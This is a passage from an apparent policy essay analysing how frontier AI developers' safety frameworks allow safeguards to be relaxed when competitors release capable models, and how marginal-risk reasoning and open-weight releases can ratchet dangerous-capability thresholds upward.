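The Western policies that others might copy are themselves modest. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice from its peers would have scored 54%.

Frontier AI safety policies generally set thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards a company will apply once a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These three companies have also described circumstances in which they might relax these safeguards.

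OpenAI's version, from April 2025, has the most conditions. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the total risk publicly and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind is vaguer. It writes that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other organisations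 adopt similar ones.

These policies use the same reasoning as the claim that safeguards are pointless. OpenAI's last condition, that its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom. But it requires very little when the competitor's model is open-weight, because anyone can remove that model's refusals and almost any safeguard is more protective than none. Anthropic's policy had a clause that covered competitors who were only about to pass a threshold. Under a clause like that, two companies could each relax their safeguards because they expected the other to.

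Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have publicly invoked its clause, but competitors' behaviour has weakened at least one important promise. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to stop, by itself if necessary, whenever it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

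Anthropic still became stricter with its strongest models. Two months after changing the policy, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and in June it released Fable with extra safeguards. Liu reports that OpenAI announced in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. GLM-5.3 was already available for anyone to download when the two companies made these decisions.

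The best Chinese open-weight models haven't yet caused American developers to abandon safeguards on their most capable models. The clauses that would let them do so may not apply yet, because the American models are still ahead. Developers will be more tempted to use those clauses if an open-weight model catches up completely, because the safeguards will then be as burdensome as before but prevent less harm.

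### How many small steps become a large one

Judging a release by its marginal risk is sensible for a single decision, because withholding a model that is weaker than a freely available one prevents hardly any harm. METR's sample policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), applies the same reasoning to theft. It drops some requirements for protecting a model's weights if the model is inferior to an open-weight one that is already available, since thieves would gain little from stealing it.

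This becomes a problem when every developer reasons this way and each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose testers score how dangerous models are in one area from 0 to 100, and three developers all use DeepSeek's tiers with a red line at 80. At the start of the year, the strongest open-weight model scores 50 and the best closed model scores 70.

| Month | Developer | New model's score | Strongest open model before it | Best closed model | Tier |
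|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 56 | 50 | 70 | L2 |
| March | B | 62 | 56 | 76 | L2 |
| May | C | 68 | 62 | 82 | L2 |
| July | A | 74 | 68 | 88 | L2 |
| August | B | 72 | 74 | 88 | L1 |

None of these releases crosses the red line or matches the best closed model, and none adds more than six points. Yet the score of the strongest downloadable model has risen from 50 to 74. Developer B's August model scores 72, which would have put it in the strictest tier in January but puts it in the most lenient tier in August, so it needs no red-line analysis.

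A red line would eventually stop the L2 releases if the developers measured the danger correctly and didn't move the line. But the most careless developer can raise the limit for the others. If a company outside the scheme published a model that scores 85, a developer that follows the policy could classify its own model, which scores 84, as L1. That model would then need to pass only the standard checks before release, even though it is above the red line.

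Something similar happened in the summer of 2026. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models build attacks on browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in July and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in August. If DeepSeek had used this test alone, a model that scored 50% would have been rated L2 at the end of July but L1 a month later.

The choice of test matters as much as the date. GLM-5.3 would be L2 based on ExploitBench, where it was far behind Anthropic's Fable 5, at 78.0%. It would be L3 based on CyberGym, which tests for finding known flaws, because it scored slightly higher than Fable 5 there. DeepSeek relies on experts to settle such cases, and they may not always choose the stricter answer when the company wants to publish.

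Closed developers also raise the boundary between L2 and L3, and the "absolute frontier" that Moonshot has promised not to extend, each time one of them releases a better model. When an open-weight model catches up, closed developers have a stronger case for relaxing their own safeguards. Özcan and colleagues describe open and closed models as advancing "in a tight loop". Rules that refer only to competitors will loosen as both advance.

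Marginal risk can be zero for every developer while the total risk is large. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and publishing one or more of them would cause 100 units of harm in total. If each company is sure that the others will publish, each can correctly conclude that its own release adds no harm. All three then publish, and the 100 units of harm follow.

One remedy is to compare new models with those from a fixed date. In the example above, developer A would then have to justify a 24-point rise since January for its July model, rather than a six-point rise since May. DeepSeek's requirement to record each release's cumulative contribution partly does this, but it will have much less effect if the company still bases its decisions on the tiers.

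A developer that adopts a fixed baseline alone would eventually have to withhold a model no more dangerous than one its competitors had already published. This would put the developer at a disadvantage and make the public hardly any safer. A fixed baseline can hold only if the developers of all the strongest open-weight models accept it or their governments require them to.
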